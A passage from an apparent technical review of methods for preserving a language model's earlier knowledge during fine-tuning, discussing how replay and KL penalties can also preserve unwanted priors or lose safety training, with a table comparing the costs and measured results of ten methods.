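Retention methods also preserve unwanted priors. A KL penalty protects false beliefs and stereotypes as well as correct facts, and replaying web text reinforces whatever the model learned from it. This is an inference from how the methods work, because these experiments tested only knowledge and skills. Post-training, for example, made Tice and colleagues' ordinary model less likely to choose misaligned actions. A strong penalty on changing its answers to such questions would have prevented most of that improvement.

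Developers therefore have to choose which old behaviour to protect. They can leave out prompts on which the model should change, or correct the old model's answers before using them as targets. They can't make this choice by pulling every weight equally toward its old value or by simply averaging the old and new weights. Averaging may also partly undo a correction that fine-tuning made.

The choice of replay text also matters for retaining wanted behaviour. The documents that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote from an empty prompt resembled pretraining data, which rarely shows an assistant refusing a request. Replaying them might preserve the model's knowledge of science but not the effects of its safety training.

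### Costs and results compared

The figures below come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The exceptions are the L2 pull, LoRA, averaging and weighted examples, which Sanyal and colleagues compared on the same two language models. For these four, the table gives the fall in average general ability and the score in mathematics relative to ordinary fine-tuning, with Gemma first and Llama second. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered general ability by 5.9 points for Gemma and 11.0 points for Llama.

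| Method | Old data needed | Extra cost | Measured retention | Effect on new learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% replay (Bethune and colleagues) | About 600,000 tokens in one run | Somewhat longer training | Little rise in loss on pretraining text | Little, sometimes a benefit |
| KL penalty on self-generated text (Marek and colleagues) | None | Generating text and running the old model on it | Almost no fall on three knowledge tests | Little, if the model has spare capacity |
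| Adaptive replay (Lu and colleagues) | Stored examples of earlier tasks | About 5% more time than fixed replay | General knowledge 59.2, against 57.6 without replay | Competition mathematics 31.7, against 28.6 |
| L2 pull (Sanyal and colleagues) | None | A second copy of the weights | Falls of 1.7 and 2.8 points | 0.5 and 0.1 points lower |
| EWC (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations*) | Old data or a substitute | Fisher values and a second copy of the weights | 83% of known facts, against 78% | None at the best strength |
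| Learning without Forgetting (Wang and colleagues) | None | Running the old model on new prompts | GSM8K 3.0% against 2.9% in Llama, 28.7% against 11.1% in Qwen | 6 and 12 points lower |
| Freezing all but the output layer (Sanyal and colleagues, images) | None | Less than ordinary fine-tuning | No fall | 15 points lower |
| LoRA (Sanyal and colleagues) | None | Less memory than ordinary fine-tuning | Falls of 3.2 and 2.9 points | About 3 points lower in both |
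| Equal averaging (Sanyal and colleagues) | None | Almost none | Falls of 0.7 and 1.5 points | About 10 points lower in both |
| Weighted examples (Sanyal and colleagues) | None | One pass of the old model over the new data | Falls of 0.5 and 1.6 points | 0.8 and 1.4 points lower |
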